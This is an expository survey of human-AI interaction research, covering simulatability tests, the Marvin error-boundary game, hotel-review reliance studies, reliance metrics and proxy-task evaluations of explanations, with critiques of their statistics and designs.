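The model classified the excerpt "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. It also classified the altered version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", as positive. Among the students given LIME or prototype explanations, three of six correctly predicted the second result before seeing the explanations, and five of six did afterwards.

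LIME could have helped with this item. "Funny" and "moment", together with the baseline, came to 1.04, and the main word against the film, "sucks", had a weight of only −0.23. Even if "bothers" counted just as heavily against it, the total would be 0.58, still above 0.5. To get the item right, a student had to set aside her own reading of the review, which would probably have led her to answer "negative".

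In the second example, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It classified the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. After seeing explanations, only seven of thirteen students predicted this change, and no explanation method improved on its first-round score.

Anchor's rule was that the model would answer "positive" if the sentence contained "bittersweet". The altered sentence doesn't, so the rule doesn't apply. LIME's baseline was 0.91 and none of its five words had a weight larger than 0.04 in either direction, so a student who did the arithmetic would have expected the output to stay positive. The decision-boundary method ended in a different negative sentence, about a "sappy" film, and it is hard to tell whether "teary" is close enough to "sappy" to turn the output negative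 too. The prototype was a review of another film, with no important words marked.

Someone who ignored all of this and noticed that "devoid events" sounds bad might have answered correctly. Balancing by true label can't rule this out for altered sentences, because no critic wrote them and, like the invented apartment, they have a *g*(*x*) but no recorded *f*(*x*). Hase and Bansal concede that no real review would use such wording, but they included these sentences because the model must still classify them and they wanted to assess all its possible behaviour. The result therefore matters more to an auditor than to someone who will only see the model's output on real reviews.

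### Twenty comparisons and about four tests per condition

The experiment tested five kinds of explanation on two datasets, which makes ten conditions, so 39 tests come to about four per condition. Many responses came from the same few people answering the same items. The researchers allowed for this by resampling both students and items when they calculated the intervals, which is one reason the intervals are so wide. The interval for LIME's gain on incomes runs from 2 to 20 points and overlaps heavily with Anchor's, so the experiment doesn't show that LIME is better than Anchor.

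If no explanation had any effect, twenty tests at the 5% level would still produce one significant result on average, and Hase and Bansal found two. They report no correction for this, whereas Slack and colleagues multiplied every *p*-value by 28, the number of tests they had considered. Multiplying by 20 would turn Hase and Bansal's .014 into .28 and their .032 into .64. This correction is stricter than necessary because the twenty tests reuse the same responses, but multiplying by 5, for the five methods within one column, still gives .07 and .16. The two gains are therefore better treated as results to test again than as findings. The nonsignificant results don't show that the explanations were useless, since most of the intervals include improvements of 10 points or more.

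Another weakness, which González and colleagues point out, is that everyone did the round without explanations first. By the final phase of the forward test, students had studied the 16 examples twice and had already answered every item once, so some of any gain could come from practice. A group that repeated the examples without explanations would have settled this. Three of the five forward changes are slightly negative, so practice probably didn't add much, unless tiredness cancelled it out.

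Some students also said they had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they needed it. So a low forward score can mean that an explanation was uninformative or that the student forgot it. González and colleagues argue that people can't learn a model's behaviour from so few examples, so they rely on what they already believe about the task.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tried to fix the memory problem. Their 173 participants predicted whether a model would call a hotel review genuine or fake, with one test review after every two training reviews. During training they could also edit each review and see how the model's output changed. Explanations still made no significant difference to prediction accuracy, which was between 53% and 61% in every group. People judge such reviews correctly only about 60% of the time, and the models were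 right on almost 90%. Someone who gave their own opinion of each review would therefore match a model about 58% of the time, if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. The participants may have learned almost nothing that helped them predict the model's output.

The same participants did show some knowledge of the model when they had to change its output, a task close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim first meant by counterfactual simulation. One group had trained with lists of the words most typical of each answer, taken from a simpler model that imitated the main one. When tested without the lists, this group flipped the output on 32% of reviews, about 19 percentage points more than people who had trained without explanations. They knew some of the words that shift the model's output, but not enough to predict the combined effect of all the words in a review.

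### The design after 2020

Hase and Bansal's gains are now mostly of historical interest because they concern two small classifiers, but other researchers still use their procedure. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases, with people and language models making predictions before and after seeing explanations. Using a language model as the test-taker revives an old problem, because it can predict the output without using the explanation, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

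*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) still has both of the original faults. Its participants predicted a model's output on 20 texts from each of two datasets while looking at explanations of those same outputs. The researchers had picked texts on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time, so a participant who ignored the explanations and gave each text's true label would also have scored 80% to 90%.

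## Learning when an AI adviser is wrong in a factory game

When participants priced apartments with the model's prediction on the screen, a good estimate could come from knowing the housing market or from knowing the model's faults. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a game in which only the second kind of knowledge helps. (The lead author is Gagan Bansal, not the Mohit Bansal of the film-review experiment.)

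Players stand at an imaginary assembly line and decide whether each object is defective. They see a few of its features, such as size, colour and shape, and an AI called Marvin recommends a label. A player can accept the recommendation or press "compute", which always produces the right label. The game then pays her:

| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
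| Compute | 0 | 0 |

The compute button stands for doing the work oneself, and its cost is the 4 cents the player might have earned by accepting.

A player can learn which objects Marvin gets wrong. She can't learn *f*, however long she plays, because the game assigns the true labels at random. She can't learn to predict Marvin's labels either, because they match the random ones wherever Marvin is right, and she sees them before she decides anyway. She is like Zoe, the imagined participant who knew only *z*, except that Zoe could reverse the model's wrong answers and score 100. Marvin's players have no button for reversing an answer, so knowing about an error only saves them 16 cents.

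### The error boundary and three of its properties

Bansal and colleagues define a model's error boundary as a function that is true where the model is correct and false where it errs, which is *z* with its two values swapped. It differs from the model's decision boundary, *g*. Suppose Marvin is wrong about every small circle, labeling some defective and others fine. It also gives both labels to large squares, but those labels are all right. Then *g* separates the objects labeled "defective" from those labeled "fine", while the error boundary separates small circles from everything else.

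The researchers varied three things that might make such a boundary hard to learn:

- Parsimony is the simplicity of the error rule. "Marvin fails on small circles" needs one pair of conditions. "Marvin fails on small circles and on red squares" needs two pairs, so it is less parsimonious.
- Stochasticity is how loosely the errors follow the rule. If Marvin fails on every small circle and on nothing else, there is none. If it fails on only 85% of small circles, or also fails on some large squares, the boundary is stochastic.
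- Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each object. "Small circles" is the same rule whether players see three features or seven, but with seven they have many more possible rules to eliminate.

### Why accepting pays only above 80%

Let *p* be the chance that Marvin is right about an object. Accepting then earns on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents,

and computing earns nothing, so accepting pays only if *p* is greater than 0.8. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, describes experiments with the same game in which Marvin was right 80% of the time overall. Someone who accepted all of 100 recommendations would expect 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents, the same as someone who always computed. A player who knew every error would earn $3.20.

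A score well above zero is therefore good evidence that a player knows something about *z*. A low score is harder to interpret because it also depends on how cautious she is. In a game with 50 circles and 50 squares, Marvin might get 90% of the circles and 70% of the squares right. Three players who have all worked out these percentages could still score differently. One accepts advice on the circles only and earns 45 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 100 cents. Another wants to be 95% sure before accepting advice, so she always computes and earns nothing. The third needs to be only 60% sure, so she accepts everything and also earns nothing. All three know the same things about Marvin, but showing this would require a separate measure of their willingness to override it.

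If Marvin's errors follow an exact rule, a player's caution affects how much she earns only until she is certain of the rule.

### One player's hundred rounds

Bansal and colleagues trace the choices of one player who saw three features and whose Marvin failed on small circles. Early on she accepted advice about a small red circle and lost 16 cents, after which she began to compute for small red circles. For a while she seems to have avoided taking advice on red circles in general. This rule wrongly covered large red circles, which Marvin got right, and missed small blue ones. She lost money on several small blue circles before she started to compute for those too. Then she accepted advice on a small red circle again and lost another 16 cents. After that she computed for every small circle. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

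The researchers inferred her beliefs at each stage from her choices instead of asking her, but a refusal can come from a hunch or nerves as well as from a rule. Bansal describes another experiment with the same game in which the researchers asked players when they thought Marvin was wrong, then graded the answers without looking at the scores. Players with the correct rule earned the most, players with part of it came next, and those who were unsure or wrong earned the least. This is the best evidence that the score reflects *z*ᴴ, despite the complication with caution.

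### Which errors were hard to learn

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers per condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They present the results in charts, without significance tests, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

Players earned less when the error rule had two pairs of conditions instead of one, and generally earned less as the number of features rose from two to seven. But adding conditions to a single rule raised scores, even though a longer rule is less parsimonious by the researchers' definition. They attribute the increase to the errors becoming more specific.

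For people who learn object by object, the number of kinds of object a rule covers may matter more than the length of the rule. If every feature has two possible values, a rule with *k* conditions on objects with *n* features covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ kinds. With three features, "small circles" covers two kinds, red and blue, which the player above learned one at a time. With seven features, it covers 32, and adding a third condition, as in "small red circles", halves that number.

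To test the effect of stochasticity, the researchers compared four versions of Marvin. In three, Marvin erred only on objects covered by the rule, and did so 100%, 85% or 70% of the time. Players' choices improved over the rounds with all three, though more slowly when the errors were less regular. In the fourth, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the rest, and the share of players who chose the best action stayed close to 50%.

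The payoffs probably contributed to that last result. Outside the rule, this Marvin was right 85% of the time, just above the 80% threshold, so accepting earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4. Over 40 such objects, 85% is 34 right answers and 80% is 32, so even a player who had found the rule could easily miss that accepting was worthwhile. She would also have lost little by computing every time.

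### The missing quarter

To remove people who were clicking at random, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, which left about 19 per condition. But an honest player who never works out the rule also gets a low score, and the experiment was partly meant to find out how many people fail this way.

Suppose that all 25 workers in an easy condition earn $1.20, while in a hard one 19 earn $1.20 and six learn nothing and earn nothing. The averages are $1.20 and $0.91, but dropping the six lowest earners from each condition makes both $1.20. The published charts therefore show results for people who learned reasonably well, and may understate how much harder some conditions were. Excluding workers based on a check unrelated to the score, like the screening test in the film-review experiment, would have avoided this.

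### Real models have untidier errors

Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a real model's errors may look random to the person using it. The developers may have accepted some errors near the decision boundary to keep the model simple. The person may not see the features that distinguish the model's failures from its successes. The outcome itself may be partly unpredictable.

How clearly a model's errors follow a pattern depends on the model and on how researchers sort the cases. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one tests, then looked for skills on which a language model got at least a third of the problems wrong. They found five such skills for GPT-3.5-turbo, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the more capable GPT-4o,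 which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who had learned to avoid GPT-4o for that skill would still meet almost 89% of its errors elsewhere, much like players of the fourth Marvin. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that another way of sorting the problems might reveal clearer patterns. Both models are also now old.

Developers also replace real models. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a companion experiment in which the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. For some players, the new errors all fell within the old rule, for example when "blue squares" became "small blue squares", and their scores improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right, and they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Bansal explains that the researchers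 extrapolated the old Marvin's scores from earlier experiments, which weakens this comparison.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Marvin's players had to discover the AI's errors by losing money, but other researchers have tried to teach people about such errors in advance. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) found only a few small regions of error in a leading question-answering model, so they built a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty workers practised on nine chosen questions, and after each one they saw the AI's answer and wrote down a lesson about when to trust it. They then faced 15 new questions, which they could either answer themselves or hand to the AI without seeing its answer.

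Half of the 50 taught workers wrote down correct lessons about the AI, such as that it is bad at a certain topic. Their answers scored 62.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct wording, against 53.5 for the other half. The workers were not randomly assigned to these halves, so the better half may simply have been more careful. All 50 together scored 58.2, about the same as an untaught group that could see the AI's answers (57.6).

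The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so handing questions over at random would have scored about 47%. Workers with the right lessons scored 53.4% on the questions they handed over. If they had followed those lessons, that score should have been close to 100% on the topics the lessons covered. These workers could state where the AI failed and had their notes on the screen, but they did not consistently act on them.

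Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, had more success with a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Players could hand half of their soldiers to an AI that the researchers had rigged to fail in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. After receiving explanations of the AI's actions, players made better choices about when to use it and scored higher. Some also lured enemies out of the bottom left, so a higher score could come from preventing the AI's errors as well as from predicting them. But other players rejected correct explanations because no human would fail that way.

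With real models, the effect of teaching has varied by task. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people computer-generated descriptions of where a model was strong or weak. The teaching raised people's accuracy by 5.2% when they worked with a model to find traffic lights in noisy images, but had no effect when they used a language model to answer multiple-choice exam questions.

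Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam experiment with the same descriptions but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. Someone may know that the model is likely to be wrong but be unable to answer the question herself, so her accuracy won't show what she knows about the model. Marvin's players did not have this problem because they had the compute button. Of 20 participants, 18 made better judgments after the teaching than before (*p* = 0.0009). The participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They answered the same questions both times and there was no untaught group, so practice may explain some of the gain.

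On some subjects, the teaching also made participants worse at anticipating the model's failures. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, though it rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them.

Researchers can also measure how much people rely on an AI after watching it fail, without asking where they expect it to fail next. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people saw an AI make errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks, with the errors on either the easy tasks or the hard ones. The more errors people saw, the less they would pay to use the AI. A lower price may mean only that they thought the AI was worse in general. The researchers propose a follow-up that varies how easy the pattern of errors is to learn, as Bansal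 and colleagues did with Marvin.

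## Accuracy and reliance when people judge deceptive hotel reviews

Unlike the factory game, most experiments on AI advice use a real task, and the researchers count each participant's correct final answers. It is hard to tell from this count what a participant understood. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used this measure to compare ways of helping people spot fake hotel reviews, and other researchers have since re-analysed their data twice.

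### Nine groups, twenty reviews each

The reviews came from a collection of 1,600 covering 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk invented the rest. The model was a linear classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. It was trained on 80% of the reviews and correctly classified 87% of the other 320.

Participants, also from Mechanical Turk, practised on three reviews and then judged 20 of those 320. They earned 5 cents per review, plus 2 cents for each correct answer. Each group had 80 people.

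One group had no help. Three groups saw explanations without the model's prediction. One of these saw the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in one colour, another saw the same words in a heatmap with darker shades for larger weights, and the third saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. The highlighting did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", because that could have revealed the prediction.

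The other five groups saw the prediction. One saw nothing else, and the others also saw a heatmap, the two examples, a heatmap of randomly chosen words, or a statement that the model was about 87% accurate. Lai and Tan report these accuracies:

| Help | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Prediction only | 61.9% |
| Prediction and examples | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and stated accuracy | 74.6% |
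| Model alone | 87% |

Without help, people did no better than chance. Showing them explanations without the model's prediction raised accuracy slightly, and the increase was statistically significant for both kinds of highlighting but not for the examples.

### Learning the task, catching errors or copying

A participant who sees the model's prediction can become more accurate in three ways. She may get better at recognising fake reviews, which improves *f*ᴴ. She could learn, for example, that fake reviews tend to contain more superlatives and to focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip (*To Err Is AI!*, 2024). She may get better at noticing when the model is wrong, which improves *z*ᴴ. Or she may copy the model more often. Copying every prediction would have given her 87% accuracy, more than any group achieved.

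The groups that saw explanations without the prediction give the clearest evidence about *f*ᴴ, because they had no answer to copy. One participant described looking for "my" and "I", which appeared often in a fake practice review. Lai and Tan suspect that the highlighting might not have helped without the practice reviews.

For the group that saw the prediction and a heatmap, we can estimate how much copying contributed. These participants gave the model's answer on 78.7% of reviews, a figure that Lai and Tan call trust and that other researchers call agreement. Suppose someone follows the model on a share *t* of reviews, chosen without regard to whether it is right. With two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so her expected accuracy is

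0.87*t* + 0.13(1 − *t*) = 0.13 + 0.74*t*.

For *t* = 0.787, that is 71.2%. The group scored 72.5%, so its judgment about which predictions to follow added only about one percentage point.

The same two figures show how often the group followed right and wrong predictions. Call these shares *r* and *w*. Then

agreement: 0.87*r* + 0.13*w* = 0.787
accuracy: 0.87*r* + 0.13(1 − *w*) = 0.725

which gives *r* ≈ 0.79 and *w* ≈ 0.74. People followed the model almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Lai and Tan found that all five groups with predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones, but the difference was significant in only two, and this group was not one of them. They conclude that people can "somewhat" tell the two apart, which seems fair as long as "somewhat" is read as "barely" for the heatmap group.

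Another of their experiments shows even more directly that accuracy can rise without understanding. Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the model was only 50% accurate, without changing its predictions. When there are two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing. Yet these participants followed the model more, and were significantly more accurate, than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. When the researchers added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement with the model fell by about 10% and participants' accuracy by about 7%, apparently because the clearer wording helped people understand the false warning.

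### Beating both the person and the model

Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. No group in the table achieved it. The best group scored more than 23 points above unaided people but 12 points below the model alone.

The experiment gave them little chance of doing so. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, calculated how well an ideal decision maker would do if she chose, for each review, between the model's answer and an unaided person's answer. She would barely beat the model, because the unaided answers were so close to chance. The researchers concluded that the design was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

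They also re-analysed an experiment with law-school admission questions, for which Gagan Bansal and colleagues had chosen an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice achieved complementary performance in that experiment. Whether a study finds complementary performance therefore depends partly on how good a model the researchers pick, which is separate from how well the participants understand that model.

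Researchers also measure two ways of misusing advice separately. Overreliance usually means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. The heatmap group accepted about 74% of wrong predictions and rejected about 21% of right ones. Underreliance still lowered the group's accuracy more, by about 18 points compared with about 10 for overreliance, because wrong predictions were rare. Someone who accepted every prediction would have had the highest score in the study despite an overreliance rate of 100%.

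### An answer before the advice and one after

Researchers can check whether a prediction changed someone's mind by asking for their answer before and after showing them the prediction, as in the third apartment experiment. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used this two-step procedure with genuine and deceptive reviews.

Suppose Ada and Ben each judge 100 reviews in this way. Each gets 60 right at first, and the AI is right on 80. The last two columns show how many each gets right after seeing the advice.

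| First answer | AI's prediction | Reviews | Ada right at the end | Ben right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 72 | 72 |

Their final accuracy is the same, but they used the advice differently. Two ratios, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, capture this:

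- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases the person corrected, among those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Ada's is 18/30 = 60% and Ben's is 12/30 = 40%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases where the person kept her answer, among those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. Ada's is 4/10 = 40% and Ben's is 10/10 = 100%.

Both ratios require the first answer. If Ada had answered only once, we would know that she was right on 68 of the 80 reviews where the AI was right, but not that she was already right on 50 of them before seeing the AI's answer. Lai and Tan's participants answered only once, so we can't calculate either ratio for them.

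The ratios are more informative together. Someone who switches to the AI's answer at random in a share *s* of disagreements should have a relative AI reliance of *s* and a relative self-reliance of 1 − *s*, which add up to 100%. Ada switched in 24 of 40 disagreements, and her ratios match what random switching at that rate would give on average. Ben's add up to 140%, so he could tell good advice from bad. A study that reported only relative AI reliance would have ranked Ada above him.

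Even so, Ben's ratios do not show that he understood the AI. He may know which reviews the AI gets wrong, or he may only know which of his own answers he can be sure of.

A combined reliance score can rise even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, which combines following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as a single recommendation and by 3.8 points when the researchers broke it into parts. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.515). The researchers caution that the gain does not show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

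Asking for a first answer could also change how people use the advice. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation immediately, while others made their own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy, though the re-analysis suggests that this conclusion should be reconsidered. The first answer may also depend on the AI, as in the pilot of the apartment experiment.

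### Relying too little, or on the wrong cases

Ada accepts 16 of the AI's 20 wrong predictions, so by the usual definition her overreliance is 80%. Guo and colleagues object that this definition combines two faults. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. They define reliance as how often a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and compare it with how often an ideal decision maker would do so.

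A reader who could tell which answer was right in each of the 40 disagreements would take the AI's answer in 30 of them and finish with 90 right answers. Ada took it in only 24, so she relied on the AI too little. If she had chosen 24 cases where the AI was right, she would have finished with 84 right answers, but she finished with 72. Of the 18 she lost, 6 came from relying on the AI too little and 12 from relying on it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and express each as a share of the most an ideal decision maker could gain over the better of the person and the AI.

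Ben took the AI's answer in 12 disagreements, and it was correct every time. All 18 of his lost points are reliance loss. He might improve just by learning that the AI is usually right when they disagree. Ada needs help telling which of its predictions are wrong.

On the law-school questions, Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI too often, but this caused little of their loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions. On the hotel reviews, people who were told the model's accuracy had similar reliance loss to people who saw a heatmap, but smaller discrimination loss. This is puzzling because people see the same "87% accurate" message for every review, so they can't use it to tell which predictions are wrong. Perhaps it led them to override the model only when they felt sure.

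This part of the analysis also requires each person's unaided answer, to compare with the AI's. Lai and Tan did not collect one from people who saw predictions, so the unaided answers must come from other participants. The analysis is therefore weaker evidence about individual choices than a two-step experiment, in which each person answers before and after seeing the prediction.

### What recent studies report

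Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. They counted how many used each measure:

| Measure | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 |
| Switching to the AI's answer | 8 |
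| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

Twenty of the 22 studies used a procedure with at least two steps. Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these counts do not represent the whole field. Across all experiments, accuracy is probably an even more common measure, and two-step procedures are probably less common.

More studies measured overreliance than underreliance, which Raees and Papangelis think researchers somewhat overlook. In an experiment like Lai and Tan's, where people lose more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice, measuring only overreliance would miss most of the loss.

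The same name can also refer to different calculations. The review's main text defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice, but the formula in its appendix divides the number of times the AI led a person to change a right answer to a wrong one by the number of initial disagreements. Ada made 6 such changes in 40 initial disagreements, so her overreliance is 15% by the formula, compared with 80% by the main text's definition. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) avoids some of this ambiguity by giving a formula for each of its measures, including agreement, switching and both relative ratios.

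### How much an explanation could have helped

An accuracy of 72.5% does not show whether the heatmap gave people most of the help that any explanation could give, or only a small part of it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) tried to find out by using a different benchmark on the hotel reviews.

Their ideal decision maker knows how a review's features relate to whether it is fake, and always gives the more probable answer. She scores 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If she can't read the review, she can only guess, and she averages about 0.5 because half of the collection is fake. If she can read it, her average score is *R*. The theoretical value of an explanation is the difference, *R* − 0.5.

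An ideal decision maker, who could already draw every useful conclusion from the text, would learn nothing new from a heatmap or any other explanation, because explanations are computed from the text and the model's prediction. The prediction would not help her either, since the model worked from the same text. Real people miss things in the text, and an explanation can help them notice these, but at best it would raise their score to the ideal decision maker's.

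The behavioural value is what the explanation did for actual people: their average score with it, minus the average score of people without it. Here that is just the difference in accuracy from the group that saw only the prediction. For the heatmap, 72.5% − 61.9% gives 10.6 points. The published estimates are:

| Explanation shown with the prediction | Behavioural value | 95% confidence interval |
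|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The benchmark shows how large a gain in accuracy is compared with the gain that was possible. According to Guo and colleagues, the answers of people without an explanation were worth only about 0.1 more than guessing, roughly a fifth of the theoretical value. That value must therefore be around 0.4 to 0.5, so the ideal decision maker would be right on at least nine reviews in ten. The heatmap raised people's accuracy by 10 points, or 0.10, which is at most a quarter of the theoretical value.

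It also shows that the ideal decision maker could gain 40% to 50% of the theoretical value from the heatmap or the examples alone, but would have to read the review to gain the rest.

The 2025 analysis also covers an experiment in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. Explanations changed accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.01. They contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own judgments already contained. Guo and colleagues argue that the experimenters could have predicted this failure by first testing a few people without explanations.

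The two re-analyses of the hotel reviews seem to disagree about how much room there was for improvement because they used different ideal decision makers. The 2024 decision maker had to choose between a person's answer and the model's, so she could not fix a case where both were wrong. The 2025 decision maker could work out her own answer from the text. The 2025 benchmark therefore measures how much people could gain by getting better at *f*, which does not require knowing anything about *g* or *z*.

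The behavioural value also does not separate understanding from copying. The random heatmap highlighted words unrelated to the model's reasons, yet it produced about two-thirds of the real heatmap's gain. Lai and Tan found that it also made people agree with the model significantly more often than the prediction alone did, so much of the random heatmap's gain probably came from copying. The real heatmap raised agreement further (78.7% against 73.4%, *p* < 0.001), so its extra 3 points of accuracy may also be partly due to copying. The confidence intervals for the two gains also overlap heavily.

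### What the benchmark assumes

To calculate the ideal score, the researchers have to know the true answers and how they relate to everything the decision maker sees. This is difficult with text because no two reviews are alike, so an ideal decision maker who had seen the label of each one would remember it and score 100%. Guo and colleagues therefore grouped similar reviews and let her learn only how often the reviews in each group were fake. They chose the number of groups so that she scored at most 0.01 higher on the data she learned from than on data held back for testing.

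Once the reviews are grouped, the ideal decision maker knows less than someone who reads a whole review, so her score is no longer guaranteed to be the highest possible. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that experimenters show participants the same simplified information. Lai and Tan ran their study years before this recommendation and showed participants the full reviews, so the benchmark is only an estimate of the highest score those participants could have reached.

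The researchers also had to recreate the explanations, because the dataset did not include the ones people had seen. This affects the estimates of how much information the heatmaps and examples contained, but not the behavioural values, which depend only on people's recorded answers.

The benchmark also assumes that people know nothing relevant beyond the text. One of Lai and Tan's participants had managed a hotel and read many guests' comment cards, and that experience could in principle provide information the benchmark leaves out. When researchers suspect that people have such knowledge, Guo and colleagues suggest giving the ideal decision maker people's unaided answers as well as the text. If her score rises, people knew something the text did not contain.

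Finally, the benchmark depends on how the researchers score mistakes. Lai and Tan's task treats missing a fake review and flagging a genuine one as equally bad. For a travel site, one mistake might be much worse than the other, which would change both the ideal decision maker's choices and the value of an explanation. When the right payoffs are unclear, Guo and colleagues propose calculating the theoretical value under many scoring rules and reporting the lowest.

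## Whether tests about the model predict decisions made with it

Lai and Tan's participants decided whether hotel reviews were fake, while Hase and Bansal's students only predicted a classifier's answers. Researchers call a test like the students' a proxy task when they use it in place of the real decision. A proxy task is useful to designers only if the explanation that looks best in it is also the best one for people making the real decision. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of food.

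### One set of meals and two questions

The 24 photographs each showed a plate of food. For each plate, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. It was right on 18 of the 24 plates (75%).

In the proxy task, 183 people saw each plate with its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's decision. In the actual task, a separate experiment, 102 people decided for themselves whether the plate reached the percentage. Sixty-five of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI.

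The researchers designed two kinds of explanation. Inductive explanations showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, and left participants to draw a conclusion from these examples. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so that participants could reason from what is generally true of those ingredients. Everyone who saw explanations saw inductive ones for half of the plates and deductive ones for the other half.

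When the AI was wrong, a careful reader could see why from its explanation. For one plate of churros with chocolate, the examples showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. For another plate, the AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, and listed those as ingredients.

### The two tasks favoured different explanations

| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredients | Actual task: examples | Actual task: ingredients |
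|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Chose this AI as more trustworthy | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers, all plates | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Correct answers, AI right | about 72% | about 72% | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers, AI wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the published ones, given that the AI was right on three-quarters of the plates.)

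People who predicted the AI's decisions (the proxy task) trusted it more when it gave examples (*p* = .02), while people who made the decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients (*p* = .01). People in the proxy task were also asked which AI they would rather use if they had to assess the fat content of meals, and 62% chose the one that gave examples. Among people who actually had to assess the meals, 63% chose the one that listed ingredients.

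The proxy task also failed to show a difference in performance. In the actual task, people who saw examples correctly judged 63% of the plates that the AI got wrong, compared with only 48% for people who saw ingredient lists (*F*(1, 64) = 7.02, *p* = .01). In the proxy task, scores on such plates were almost the same with either explanation. A designer who relied on the proxy task would therefore have concluded that people perform equally well with either explanation. A designer who relied on preferences in the actual task would have chosen ingredient lists, even though people caught fewer errors with them.

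This difference did not appear in overall accuracy because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the plates, and people did slightly better with ingredient lists on the other plates.

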